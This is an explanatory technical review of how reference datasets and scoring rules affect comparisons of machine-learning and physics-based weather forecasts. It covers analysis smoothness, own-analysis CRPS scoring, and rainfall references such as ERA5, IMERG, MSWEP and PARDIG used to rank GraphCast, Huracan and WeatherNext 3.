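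Microsoft's Huracan (Ni, Weyn and colleagues, 2025) is closer to conventional practice. Its assimilation network starts from its own earlier estimate and corrects it with new satellite, balloon and station data. The developers started 48 independent copies of this cycle from the same ERA5 field for October 1, 2023, and ran them for three months before the 2024 test year began. Huracan's analysis is the mean of the 48 copies. Huracan, too, was trained to match ERA5, and Ni and colleagues accept that it will have learned some of ERA5's biases.

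### Why the analysis comes out smooth

Suppose the observations don't show whether a band of moist air lies over a grid cell, so the humidity there is equally likely to be 8 or 4 grams per kilogram. If a network estimates 8, its squared error is 0 half the time and 16 the other half, which averages 8. If it estimates 6, the squared error is always 4. Training to minimize the mean squared error therefore favours 6, even though the true humidity is never 6. Over a whole map, the network blurs every sharp feature whose position the observations don't determine.

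HealDA was trained with a variant of this target that gives large errors less weight, but its analysis was still blurred. Gupta and colleagues measured how much each field varies at each spatial scale and found that HealDA had less fine detail than ERA5 for almost every variable. The exception was 500 hPa height, which had some extra small-scale noise. That field consists mostly of patterns thousands of kilometres wide, so it has little fine detail to lose.

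The missing detail makes HealDA look more accurate than it is. At the smallest scales it differs less from ERA5 than ECMWF's operational analysis does, except for the height of pressure surfaces, because slightly misplaced detail adds more error than missing detail. At the larger scales that drive forecast errors, HealDA is clearly further from ERA5. Its typical error in 500 hPa height, measured against ERA5, is about 5 metres, twice that of the operational analysis.

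Huracan loses detail in a different way, through averaging. Its developers trained it with random noise and the CRPS, which discourages blurring in each copy, but they then average the copies. If the small-scale features in 48 copies were independent and had a variance of 1, the mean would have a variance of 1/48, or about 0.02. The real loss is smaller because the observations determine some features in every copy. Ni and colleagues say their analysis is slightly smoother than ECMWF's because of how they make it, and possibly also because ERA5 has a coarser grid.

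### What a smooth reference does to a score

Suppose the weather consists of large-scale patterns plus unpredictable small-scale detail with a variance of 1. A forecast of the large scales alone, with an error variance of 1, has a mean squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 against a reference that includes the detail. Against a reference that smooths out the detail, the same forecast has a mean squared error of 1.

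A forecast that adds detail in the wrong places scores 3 against the detailed reference and 2 against the smoothed one, where lower is better. The smooth forecast scores 2 and 1, so it leads by 1 on either reference. Scoring each forecast against the reference it resembles gives 1 for the smooth forecast and 3 for the detailed one, which doubles the lead to 2.

Ensembles scored with the CRPS have the same problem. Take two ensembles with the same mean, which again misses the large scales with an error variance of 1. Ensemble A has a variance of 2, which allows for both the large-scale error and the unpredictable detail. Ensemble B has a variance of 1 and allows only for the large-scale error. If all the distributions are bell curves, the expected scores are:

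| | CRPS against the detailed reference | CRPS against the smoothed reference |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A (variance 2) | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Ensemble B (variance 1) | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Against each reference, the ensemble whose variance is right for that reference scores slightly better, as it should with a proper score. But if the evaluator scores A against the detailed reference and B against the smoothed one, B appears almost 30% better.

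Gupta and colleagues argue in general terms that the CRPS is proper only when every forecast is scored against the same reference, because a forecaster who can also choose the outcome is no longer rewarded for giving honest probabilities. Their extreme example is a system whose forecast and analysis are both always climatology, the long-term average for the place and season. Every ensemble member then equals the reference and every other member, so both terms of the CRPS are zero and the system gets a perfect score without forecasting any weather.

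They accept own-analysis scoring as standard practice among physics-based centres, but consider it misleading for networks that tend to produce blurry analyses. Evaluators usually put every field on a common coarse grid, which only partly solves this problem. Regridding removes differences in detail finer than the grid, but leaves any smoothing at scales the grid can still show.

### Three systems scored on ERA5 and on HealDA

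To measure the effect, Gupta and colleagues scored three ensembles for 2022. One was ECMWF's ENS. The other two came from FourCastNet 3, a machine-learning ensemble model from Nvidia, with one started from ERA5 and the other from HealDA. They put all the forecasts on HealDA's grid and computed the CRPS against ERA5 and again against the HealDA analysis.

For humidity at 700 hPa, about 3 km up, ENS and the ERA5-started forecasts were about equal when scored against ERA5, and the HealDA-started forecasts trailed by about 18 hours of lead time. All three scored better against HealDA, by 12 to 24 hours of lead time. Gupta and colleagues equate 24 hours with roughly a decade of conventional model development. Shared errors can't explain the gain for ENS, which has no connection with HealDA, so the smoothness of the reference is the likely cause. The gain is large enough to hide the 18-hour deficit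 if the evaluator scores only the HealDA-started forecasts against HealDA.

For 500 hPa height, the scores barely changed and in places got slightly worse. This fits the explanation, since HealDA's height field is not smoother than ERA5's.

Gupta and colleagues also compared the two sets of FourCastNet 3 forecasts over many variables and levels. When both sets were scored against ERA5, the HealDA-started forecasts were worse for most of them. When each set was scored against its own analysis, the order reversed for temperature and especially humidity in the upper atmosphere, mainly between 200 and 50 hPa (roughly 12 to 20 km up). There the HealDA-started forecasts appeared up to about 20% better in CRPS. The forecasts themselves were not noticeably smoother, because FourCastNet 3 restores the missing detail as it runs.

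Scoring against ERA5 also favors the forecasts started from ERA5 during the first two days, as Gupta and colleagues point out, because those forecasts are compared with the analysis they started from. But they also compared six-hour forecasts with direct measurements that neither analysis had used. The forecasts started from HealDA had slightly larger errors for every variable they tested, most clearly for wind at 250 hPa. This suggests that HealDA really is the poorer starting point, although the gap at six hours was small.

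### Huracan against the ECMWF ensemble

Gupta and colleagues made this criticism of Huracan in particular. In August 2025, Ni and colleagues reported that Huracan was the first system to rival ENS while forecasting from observations, without a physics-based analysis. They tested forecasts of up to ten days from 100 start dates in 2024 on a 1° grid, and scored each system against its own analysis. Huracan's CRPS was better than ENS's, or within 2% of it, for 526 of 697 combinations of variable and lead time.

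They also built a stronger competitor by starting a version of their own forecast model from ECMWF's ensemble analyses. Huracan was as good as or better than this competitor in 60.8% of combinations. Both systems use the same type of forecast model, so this comparison is a better test of the analyses, but it is still weakened by the use of different references for the two systems.

Ni and colleagues defend using the mean of the copies as the analysis because weather centres do the same. They also note that Huracan, unlike ECMWF's analysis, does not use observations from the three hours after the analysis time. This disadvantage is small compared with the effect of smoothing. When Gupta and colleagues removed the last three hours of HealDA's observations, its forecasts lost only about three hours of lead time.

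Huracan's results have the pattern a smooth reference would produce. It generally does well on temperature and humidity and falls behind on pressure and the height of pressure surfaces, which smoothing hardly helps. The pattern could also arise because satellite sounders respond directly to temperature and humidity, whereas a network has to infer the height of a pressure surface from them. HealDA is also weakest on height, even when ERA5 is the reference. Both causes may be at work, and Ni and colleagues' scores can't separate them.

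Gupta and colleagues provide some evidence on how much it matters to score a system of this type against its own analysis. The table gives the CRPS in m²/s² for 500 hPa geopotential (height multiplied by gravity) and in °C for temperature. The Huracan column is for 2024, and Gupta and colleagues read its values off published charts. The other columns are for 2022.

| | ENS, on ERA5 | ENS, on own analysis | HealDA with FourCastNet 3, on ERA5 | HealDA with FourCastNet 3, on own analysis | Huracan, on own analysis |
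|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hPa geopotential, day 1 | 23.9 | 21.0 | 36.0 | 30.5 | 25 |
| 500 hPa geopotential, day 5 | 115 | 114 | 138 | 138 | 130 |
| 850 hPa temperature, day 1 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 850 hPa temperature, day 5 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 2-metre temperature, day 1 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 2-metre temperature, day 5 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

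For 850 hPa temperature on day five, the HealDA system trails ENS by 9% when both are scored against ERA5 and by 5% when each is scored against its own analysis. A shift of that size would be enough to erase Huracan's lead of about 3% over ENS in the same row. On day one, though, own-analysis scoring helped ENS more. The HealDA system's 5% lead in 2-metre temperature on ERA5 became a tie, because scoring against ERA5 had counted differences between ERA5 and ECMWF's own analysis as ENS error. The table leaves out humidity, for which Gupta and colleagues found the largest effect.

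They recommend a common reference that no network produced, such as ERA5, an operational analysis or observations, with own-analysis scores as a supplement. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) scored both ENS and their own 49-member ensemble against ERA5 for 2018. Their ensemble is based on Aardvark, an earlier network that also forecasts from raw observations. Averaged over six variables, their ensemble's CRPS was 71% worse than that of ENS on day one and between 9% and 17% worse by day ten. They had trained their network on ERA5, so the reference is unlikely to have caused the deficit. The contrast with Huracan may come more from differences between the systems than from the scoring, since Aardvark has a coarser grid of 1.5° and uses only a small fraction of the observations that weather centres assimilate.

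When ERA5 is the common reference, the models' training data again complicates the comparison. In *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting*, Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026) started four machine-learning models from ERA5 and from the US weather service's operational analysis, and some of them also from HealDA. They scored all the forecasts against ERA5, for 24 start dates in 2023. Forecasts started from ERA5 generally had the smallest errors. Seo and colleagues, who include one of HealDA's developers, warn that this doesn't show that ERA5 is more accurate, because the models had learned mainly from ERA5 and were better suited to its fields.

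Ni and colleagues revised the Huracan paper in June 2026 or later, but the new version still scores each system against its own analysis and doesn't cite HealDA. It is therefore still unknown how Huracan would rank against ENS if both were scored against ERA5, ECMWF's analysis or direct observations.

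## Rain forecasts from GraphCast and physics-based models under different rainfall datasets

Researchers mostly verify temperature and pressure forecasts against ERA5 or a weather centre's analysis. For rain, they can also use satellite, radar, gauge and blended datasets, which often disagree. GraphCast forecasts rain, but Google DeepMind left rain out of the main comparison with HRES in *GraphCast* because ERA5's rainfall has known biases. Rasp and colleagues scored rain against ERA5 in WeatherBench 2 but called this reference a "placeholder for more accurate precipitation data". Other researchers have since scored GraphCast against satellite and radar datasets. The strength of their conclusions depends on how each dataset is made.

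### How the rainfall datasets are made

ERA5's rainfall comes from short forecasts by a version of the IFS weather model. The model calculates how much water condenses and falls, using simplified formulas for storms smaller than a grid cell. Observations of humidity, temperature and wind keep the weather patterns realistic, but any fault in the storm formulas directly affects the rainfall. However, the rainfall record has no gaps in space or time.

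IMERG, NASA's satellite rainfall dataset, relies mainly on microwave sensors, which detect rain and ice in clouds, and on infrared sensors, which measure the temperature of cloud tops. It has half-hourly values since 2000 on a 0.1° grid (about 11 km), between 60° north and 60° south. NASA releases an Early version after about 4 hours, a Late version after about 12 hours and a Final version after about three months. For the Final version, NASA adjusts the satellite estimates so that their monthly totals match a gridded gauge dataset. This corrects the monthly totals but not which days the rain fell on. Wang, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) add in *MSWEP V3* that the adjustment treats every grid cell alike, even where the "gauge" value is only an interpolation between distant stations.

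Stage IV, from the US weather service, combines radar and gauges into hourly rainfall on a 4 km grid covering the contiguous United States from 2002 onwards. MRMS (Multi-Radar/Multi-Sensor) is a newer US system that updates every two minutes on a grid of about 1 km. Both have much finer detail than a global dataset. However, a radar measures the strength of an echo, which software must convert into a rain rate. Mountains can also block the beam, and far from the radar the beam passes above the rain.

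A rain gauge measures the water that reaches the ground, but only at one spot. Wind can blow up to 90% of the rain and snow past its opening. Gauges are also scarce in much of the world. Wang and colleagues calculated that only 21% of the land outside Antarctica has a daily gauge within 25 km in the archives they used. Rain can vary greatly over such distances. In Singapore, where most rain falls from small storms, the correlation between daily totals at places 33 km apart, roughly the width of one ERA5 grid cell, is only about 0.37.

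Daily gauge totals also cover different 24-hour periods in different countries. Observers in India read their gauges in the morning, so a total dated 2 July covers roughly 04 UTC on 1 July to 04 UTC on 2 July. That period overlaps a forecast for midnight to midnight UTC on 2 July by only about four hours. Wang and colleagues found that the average correlation between IMERG Late and gauges was 0.41 when they used standard UTC days and 0.52 when they matched each gauge's own day.

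MSWEP blends all these sources. For version 3, Wang and colleagues trained decision-tree models to match gauge readings using ERA5, IMERG, another satellite dataset called GSMaP, and fixed information such as terrain and latitude. They then corrected the models' estimates with daily readings from 57,666 gauges and monthly data based on about 86,000 gauges. The dataset has hourly values on a 0.1° grid from 1979 onward.

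### How well ERA5, IMERG and MSWEP match gauges

To test their models, Wang and colleagues randomly divided 31,917 gauge records into 15,959 for training and 15,958 for testing. They then compared 19 gridded datasets with the test gauges, day by day. Their main score was the Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE), which combines three kinds of agreement:

KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (β − 1)² + (γ − 1)²]

Here r is the correlation between dataset and gauge, β is the dataset's mean divided by the gauge's mean, and γ is the same ratio for the standard deviation. A perfect dataset scores 1. A dataset with a correlation of 0.7 and the right mean and variability scores 0.7. If its variability is also 20% too low, the score falls to 0.64.

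The table gives the median KGE across gauges. The MSWEP column is for the main version of the dataset before the gauge correction.

| Climate | ERA5 | IMERG Final | IMERG Late | MSWEP V3, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gauges | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Tropical | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Arid | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Temperate | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Cold | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
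| Polar | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

ERA5 and IMERG Final match rain gauges almost equally well overall, but IMERG is clearly better in the tropics and ERA5 in cold climates. Cold-climate rain and snow come mostly from large weather systems, which a model can simulate well, while tropical rain comes mostly from small storms, which are harder to simulate. Of the 14,190 gauges used in the breakdown by climate, 10,244 are in temperate or cold climates and only 1,635 are in the tropics. With more tropical gauges, IMERG would probably have come out ahead overall.

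The two datasets also have different errors. At the median gauge, ERA5 has about 26 too many wet days a year (days with at least 0.5 mm), and its heaviest days are 17% too light. IMERG Final has 3 too many wet days, and its heaviest days are 2.5% too heavy. IMERG's median wet-day error is small only because its count is too high at some gauges and too low at others, and the typical size of the error is 28 days. ERA5's error is nearly always in the same direction. A network trained on ERA5 can therefore easily learn to forecast too much light rain and too little heavy rain, and a test against ERA5 will not penalise it for doing so.

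MSWEP may not be the best reference for GraphCast, despite its high score. The score is probably somewhat too high, because Wang and colleagues assigned gauges to training and testing at random, so many test gauges must be close to a training gauge. More importantly, MSWEP uses ERA5's rainfall and temperature. North of 60°N, where satellite estimates are unavailable or unreliable, ERA5 is the only time-varying input to MSWEP's main estimate. The gauge correction can remove ERA5's errors near gauges, but not over the oceans or in large parts of Africa and the Arctic. Verification against MSWEP is therefore likely to somewhat favour models trained on ERA5.

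Similarly, GDAS, the US weather service's operational analysis, scored 0.65 in the gauge test, better than ERA5 or IMERG Final. But its rain comes from the same model that produces the forecasts of the Global Forecast System (GFS), the US counterpart of the IFS, so using it as the reference would give GFS the own-analysis advantage.

IMERG and Stage IV are better tests of GraphCast because neither uses ERA5's rainfall, but they are not neutral towards every model. *Diffusion Precipitation Generation with Medium-range Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes a network that adds rain to other models' forecasts. It attributes the network's improvement over ERA5's rainfall to closer agreement with IMERG, not to a gain in operational forecasting.

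### Two scores can give opposite orders on the same reference

The choice of score matters when comparing references because RMSE favours smooth rain forecasts, just as it favours smooth analyses. If a 20 mm storm falls in one of two neighbouring grid cells, a forecast that puts it in the other cell has an RMSE of 20 mm over the two cells, while a forecast of 10 mm in both has an RMSE of 10 mm.

Weather centres therefore use a score called SEEPS (stable equitable error in probability space) for rain. It sorts each day into dry, light or heavy and gives a penalty for the wrong category. Rasp and colleagues count a day as dry below 0.25 mm, and set the boundary between light and heavy so that light days are twice as common as heavy days at each place. The penalties depend on how often it is dry there. For a place where half the days are dry, they are:

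| | Dry day | Light rain | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast dry | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Forecast light rain | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Forecast heavy rain | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Missing heavy rain gets the largest penalty. A forecaster who always says "light rain" gets a penalty of 1 on dry days, which are half of all days, and 3 on heavy-rain days, which are a sixth, for an average of 1. Always saying "dry" or always saying "heavy" also averages 1, so a forecaster can't improve their score by forecasting the same category every day.

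With ERA5 as the reference for 2020, HRES had the best SEEPS score in WeatherBench 2, and smoother forecasts such as the ECMWF ensemble mean did worse. Rasp and colleagues note that the order was reversed on RMSE. The forecasts and the reference were the same, so the reversal came only from the change of score.

### GraphCast, GFS and IFS in the United States

*A Comparison of AI Weather Prediction and Numerical Weather Prediction Models* (2025) most directly tests whether GraphCast's lead depends on ERA5. The study ran GraphCast from the starting fields of both the IFS and GFS, and compared each version with the physics-based model that supplied those fields. It scored rain forecasts for one to seven days ahead over the contiguous United States against both ERA5 and Stage IV.

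| Score | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | Size of the errors, with extra weight on large ones | GraphCast better |
| SEEPS | Whether the forecast has the right category | GraphCast better |
| Equitable threat score | Overlap between forecast and observed rain above a set amount, adjusted for chance | GraphCast generally better, especially for small amounts |
| Fractions skill score | Agreement on how much of a neighbourhood has rain | IFS and GFS improve more than GraphCast as the neighbourhood grows |
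| Distribution of amounts | How often each amount of rain occurs | IFS and GFS closer to both references |
| Size of rain areas | Area of each connected patch of rain | GraphCast's patches too large for small amounts and much too small for large amounts |

The researchers report no reversal between ERA5 and Stage IV on any of these scores. GraphCast did not learn from Stage IV, so its lead on RMSE there cannot come from copying that dataset's errors. The lead may still come partly from smoothing, which lowers RMSE against almost any reference. Results for the fractions skill score, which counts a storm forecast in roughly the right place as a partial success, support this. IFS and GFS gained more than GraphCast as the neighbourhood grew, which suggests that they often get the intensity right but the location wrong. GraphCast also forecast intense rain less often than either of them.

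GraphCast's errors look much like ERA5's in the gauge test, with too much light rain and too little heavy rain. Training on ERA5 and training to minimise squared error would both produce this pattern, so the American results don't show which matters more. Starting GraphCast from GFS, whose fields differ more from its training data, seems to have increased the light rain further.

The SEEPS result differs from WeatherBench 2, where HRES was best. The region may explain the difference, since WeatherBench 2 covers the whole globe, including the tropics. The tests also cover different periods, and WeatherBench 2 averages rain to a coarse 1.5° grid before scoring it.

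In *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, Loveday and Hertneky (2025) compared a version of GraphCast with a high-resolution physics-based model and found that the models' ranking was sensitive to how the rain forecasts were scored. Scores that require an exact match put the finer-grid model at a disadvantage whichever reference is used.

### Heavy rain scored only against ERA5

GraphCast's reported lead over HRES for heavy rain is based only on ERA5. In *An extension of WeatherBench 2 to binary hydroclimatic forecasts*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well models predict unusually wet days. They counted a day as a wet extreme if its rainfall was above the 90th percentile of ERA5 daily totals for that grid cell in 2020. They did not repeat the test with IMERG, MSWEP or any other gauge-merged dataset.

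Their main measure was the ROC skill score, which compares the share of extremes that a forecast correctly predicts with the share of other days on which it gives a false alarm. Random forecasts score 0 and perfect forecasts score 1.

| Forecast | Day 3 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ENS | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| GraphCast, started from the operational analysis | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| GraphCast, started from ERA5 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
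| Mean of the ENS members | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| HRES | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| FuXi | 0.54 | 0.08 |

FuXi is a machine-learning model that uses separate networks for days 0–5, 5–10 and 10–15. ENS leads by a wide margin because it produces probabilities, so the score can take every possible warning threshold into account, while a single forecast gives only a yes or a no.

Among the single forecasts, GraphCast has a small lead over HRES. The version started from ERA5 is 0.02 ahead on day 3 and level on day 10, and it does not beat HRES in the tropics or over North America. The version started from the operational analysis has a smaller lead for heavier rain. For forecasts five days ahead, Zhao and colleagues report scores of 0.53 for this version and 0.46 for HRES when wet extremes are defined as the wettest 20% of days, and 0.26 and 0.24 when they are defined as the wettest 1%.

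In the study's preprint, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the machine-learning models' high skill may come from an unfair choice of reference. In the gauge test, ERA5's heaviest days were too light, which may explain the advantage. A threshold taken from ERA5 is probably too low in many places, and GraphCast, which learned the same amounts, can reach it more easily than one taken from gauges or IMERG. HRES would probably lose some skill on a different reference too, because ERA5's rain comes from an earlier version of the same model. It is unclear which would lose more, and a lead of 0.02 could easily disappear.

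### The Indian monsoon

The Indian monsoon is a good test of how much the choice of reference matters because IMERG is much better than ERA5 in tropical climates, although its KGE there is still low, at 0.37. In *How skilful are AI-based forecasts of 2023 Indian summer monsoon precipitation?*, Nizar, Schiemann and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast, FuXi and HRES against both IMERG and ERA5 rainfall from June to September 2023, at lead times of one to nine days.

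FuXi had the lowest RMSE, GraphCast the best SEEPS score, and HRES the most realistic structure. The structure score measures whether the forecast rain areas have the right shape. It is part of a method called SAL, which also scores the total amount of rain and its location. The machine-learning models spread the rain too smoothly, especially at longer lead times. No model had a significant advantage in location, total amount or the correlation between forecast and observed rain patterns.

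FuXi had the lowest RMSE but the largest error in total rainfall, because it was consistently too dry. When a storm's position is uncertain, a forecast with less rain can have a lower RMSE because it avoids some of the largest errors. Nizar and colleagues think these models' advantage in RMSE probably comes from their training, which penalises the error at each point.

As in the United States, one model scores better on RMSE and another on structure even when the reference is a dataset that GraphCast did not learn from. GraphCast's and FuXi's lower RMSE than HRES, and HRES's greater realism, therefore do not seem to depend on using ERA5 as the reference. Nizar and colleagues conclude that the choice between a machine-learning and a physics-based model should depend on what the forecaster needs.

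How evaluators process a reference dataset can matter as much as which one they choose. Luitel, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *GraphCast Skill and Systematic Biases in Indian Summer Monsoon Forecasts*, compared GraphCast's monsoon rain forecasts with IMERG Final for 2021 to 2024. In an earlier version of their analysis, GraphCast appeared to forecast 4.8 to 5.3 mm a day too much rain over the core monsoon region. They later found that converting IMERG to GraphCast's grid had removed about half of the observed rain. After they fixed the error, GraphCast was 0.7 to 1.2 mm a day too dry.

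They scored only GraphCast, so the mistake did not change a ranking. But a model with a dry bias, such as FuXi, would have looked better than GraphCast against a reference missing half its rain. Comparing the reference's average rainfall with the average on its original grid would catch this kind of error.

With the corrected data, GraphCast's daily rainfall averaged over the core region had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.92 with IMERG, but only about 63% of IMERG's variance over time. GraphCast also underestimated the heavy rain on the slopes of the Western Ghats, the mountains along India's west coast, by 15–20% one day ahead and 25–30% three days ahead.

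For many variables, errors can also be larger against observations than against a reanalysis. *MAUSAM* (2025), which evaluates seven machine-learning models during the South Asian monsoon, reports errors up to 15–45% larger against stations, rain gauges and satellite images. The models therefore look less accurate, but their ranking changes only if errors grow more for some models than for others.

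### The time of day when it rains

Rain has a daily cycle. Over land in summer, storms often develop in the afternoon as the sun heats the ground, while some regions get much of their rain at night. *Global diurnal precipitation cycle in the AI model GraphCast* (Gentile, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compares this cycle in ERA5, GraphCast and a physics-based UK Met Office model with the cycle in IMERG. The Met Office model's 5 km grid is fine enough to simulate large storms directly, but the model still uses a simplified formula for smaller ones.

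In ERA5, rain over land peaks too early in the afternoon, and too little falls at night. GraphCast has the same errors in a stronger form, with rain concentrated near midday and very little at night. The Met Office model has more realistic night-time rain in many regions, but it starts storms too early over land and produces too much rain over the oceans.

GraphCast presumably learned the early peak from ERA5, but it is less clear why it exaggerates the peak. One possible reason is that night-time storms are harder to predict from the large-scale weather than ERA5's midday rain, which follows the daily cycle of sunlight. A network that minimises squared error would then spread the night-time rain thinly.

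An evaluator who uses ERA5 as the reference would miss most of this error and could rank the models in the wrong order. The example below uses invented rainfall totals, in millimetres, for one day at a place where a lot of rain falls at night. Model A copies and exaggerates ERA5's timing, while model B forecasts night-time rain more realistically.

| Local time | Actual rain | ERA5 | Model A | Model B |
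|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00–06 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 06–12 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 12–18 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 18–24 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Whole day | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Model A has a lower RMSE than model B against ERA5 (1.0 mm vs. 1.9 mm) but a higher one against the actual rain (4.2 mm vs. 1.6 mm). Model A scores better against ERA5 only because it shares ERA5's error. IMERG would rank the models correctly here, because its timing errors average less than half an hour.

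The daily totals are all 16 mm, so a score based on them would rate both models as perfect on either reference. WeatherBench 2's main rain score and the study of wet extremes both use 24-hour totals, which avoids rewarding GraphCast for copying ERA5's timing but also hides the timing error. Detecting that error requires totals for six hours or less and a reference with reliable timing. A model with the right daily total can still forecast rain at midday when it falls at night, which matters to anyone using the forecast to decide when to expect a storm.

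## The same models trained on different rainfall datasets

GraphCast and HRES differ in their design, starting fields and source of rainfall, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. Several groups have run more controlled tests by training nearly identical models on different rainfall datasets.

A model trained on IMERG may score better against IMERG than the same model trained on ERA5 for two reasons. IMERG may be more accurate than ERA5, so the model has learned more realistic rain. The model may also have learned to reproduce IMERG's errors, which improves its score without improving its forecasts. Scoring both models against a dataset that neither was trained on largely removes the advantage from learned errors and leaves the benefit of better training data.

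Google's WeatherNext 3 allows this kind of test within a single model, because one of its rainfall outputs was trained on IMERG and another on PARDIG, a new rainfall dataset from the same team.

### How PARDIG estimates rainfall

*PARDIG* (Shalev, Rasp and colleagues, 2026) starts from the radar on the GPM Core Observatory satellite, which measures rain in patches about 5 km across, along a strip about 245 km wide. The satellite passes over any given place only once every few days and never goes beyond about 67° north or south, so PARDIG uses a neural network to estimate the rain everywhere else.

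For each hour, the network takes in four hours of weather fields from short ECMWF forecasts, along with images from geostationary satellites, which watch one side of the Earth continuously. In training, it estimates the rain at the exact places and times of the radar's readings, about 500,000 of them in the middle two hours. It outputs probabilities for 14 ranges of rain intensity. Once trained, the network can estimate rain anywhere, and the team runs it for every point on a 0.1° grid at 15-minute intervals.

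The team then converts the probabilities to a single rain rate, using cut-offs below 50% so that each rain rate occurs about as often as in the radar data. The map shows at least 1 mm an hour where the network gives that much rain a probability of at least 32%, and at least 25 mm an hour where the probability of that much is at least 16%. Taking the median would make the map too dry, because no rain is the most likely outcome almost everywhere.

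PARDIG uses no ground radar or rain gauge data, so MRMS and gauges are independent references for it. It is less independent of ECMWF's models, which supply some of its inputs. The version that goes back to 1999 also uses ERA5 rainfall.

Shalev and colleagues compared PARDIG with other datasets using the critical success index, which is the number of hits (correctly detected events) divided by the total number of hits, misses and false alarms. A perfect score is 1. The table gives hourly results against MRMS for 2016 to 2023 and against 36,678 gauges worldwide for 2018 to 2023.

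| Dataset | MRMS, at least 1 mm/h | MRMS, at least 4 mm/h | Gauges, at least 1 mm/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARDIG | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| MSWEP | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| IMERG Final | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| ERA5 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

PARDIG leads even on the gauges, where MSWEP has an advantage because it uses many of the same stations. PARDIG is less reliable for snow and in some mountains. IMERG Final does better at some stations in the Rockies and the Alps. PARDIG also has too little winter precipitation over the Alps, possibly because the satellite's radar detects snow poorly.

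While developing PARDIG, the team tried adding IMERG to the network's inputs. Scores improved against the satellite radar but got worse against independent data. IMERG is most accurate when the GPM satellite is overhead, because it uses a microwave sensor on that satellite, and the network's training examples all come from those moments. The network therefore learned to rely too heavily on IMERG. If the team had judged the two designs only against the radar data, they would have picked the worse one.

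### WeatherNext 3 scored on IMERG, radar and gauges

WeatherNext 3 produces all its rainfall forecasts in one run, from the same starting fields and with most of the network shared, which makes comparing them unusually clean. Besides the IMERG and PARDIG outputs, the model has a third, trained on rainfall from ERA5 and short HRES forecasts. For the 2024 test, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues used a version trained on data up to the end of 2023.

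| Reference | Score | Better output |
|---|---|---|
| IMERG Final, 6-hour totals | CRPS | IMERG |
| MRMS, 6-hour totals | CRPS | PARDIG |
| Gauges, 24-hour totals | CRPS | About equal |
| Gauges, 6-hour totals | Brier score | PARDIG |

The IMERG output scores better than the PARDIG output when verified against IMERG, but worse when verified against MRMS radar data. At a lead time of six hours, the PARDIG output's CRPS on MRMS is about 15% lower than the IMERG output's, according to Shalev and colleagues. The region may account for some of the reversal, since MRMS covers only the United States and IMERG covers most of the globe. But the PARDIG output also has better Brier scores against rain gauges, many of which are outside the United States.

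The tie on daily gauge totals may reflect the datasets' different strengths. IMERG Final's monthly gauge adjustment should help a model trained on it get the overall amount right. PARDIG's strength is placing rain at the right hour, and a 24-hour total hides much of that. The datasets themselves show a similar pattern, with gauge-corrected MSWEP clearly behind PARDIG on hourly rain in Europe but matching or slightly beating it on moderate daily totals.

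The output trained on ERA5 and HRES rain is a baseline for measuring the benefit of better training data. At six hours, the PARDIG output's CRPS on MRMS is about 30% lower than the baseline's and about 15% lower than the IMERG output's. If the baseline's CRPS is 100, the PARDIG output's is about 70 and the IMERG output's is about 70 / 0.85 = 82. Training on IMERG instead of ERA5 and HRES therefore cut the error by roughly 18%. None of the outputs were trained on MRMS, so this gain is real, even though the IMERG output's win over the PARDIG output on IMERG seems to come from being scored against its own training data.

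### Why the lead over older models varies from 60% to 10%

Rasp, Babenko and colleagues also compared WeatherNext 3's PARDIG output with WeatherNext 2 and ENS. At short lead times, its CRPS was lower by up to 60% on IMERG, 30% on MRMS and 10% on gauges. WeatherNext 3 ranked first on all three references, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the reference.

Drizzle probably explains much of the large gap on IMERG. Shalev and colleagues calculated the share of the Earth's surface that has at least 0.1 mm of rain in a given hour:

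| Dataset | Share of area with rain |
|---|---|
| ERA5 | 18.2% |
| HRES | 16.9% |
| IMERG Final | 10.2% |
| MSWEP | 9.6% |
| PARDIG | 7.4% |

Suppose the weather is dry, but every member of an ensemble has 0.3 mm of drizzle. If the reference is dry, this ensemble's CRPS is 0.3 mm and that of an ensemble with no rain is 0. If the reference also has 0.3 mm of drizzle, the scores swap. ENS and WeatherNext 2 produce rain like that of HRES and ERA5, so they incur this small penalty over a large area when IMERG is the reference. The PARDIG output mostly avoids it. This fits the Brier scores, which improved most for the smallest amounts, near the boundary between rain and no rain.

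Independent errors in the reference also shrink the percentage differences between models. Suppose two models have mean squared errors of 0.4 and 1.0 against the truth, so one is 60% better. If the reference has an error variance of 1, the scores become 1.4 and 2.0, and the lead falls to 30%. With a variance of 5, they become 5.4 and 6.0, and the lead falls to 10%. Noise in the reference affects the CRPS similarly, though the variance doesn't simply add to the score. Gauges introduce this noise through representativeness error. The MRMS comparison has some too, because the team kept only a sample of the radar grid's points to save computing.

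The tests also cover different places and periods. IMERG includes the oceans, where ERA5's excess drizzle is largest, whereas MRMS and most gauges cover land. The gauge test uses 24-hour totals, which hide timing errors.

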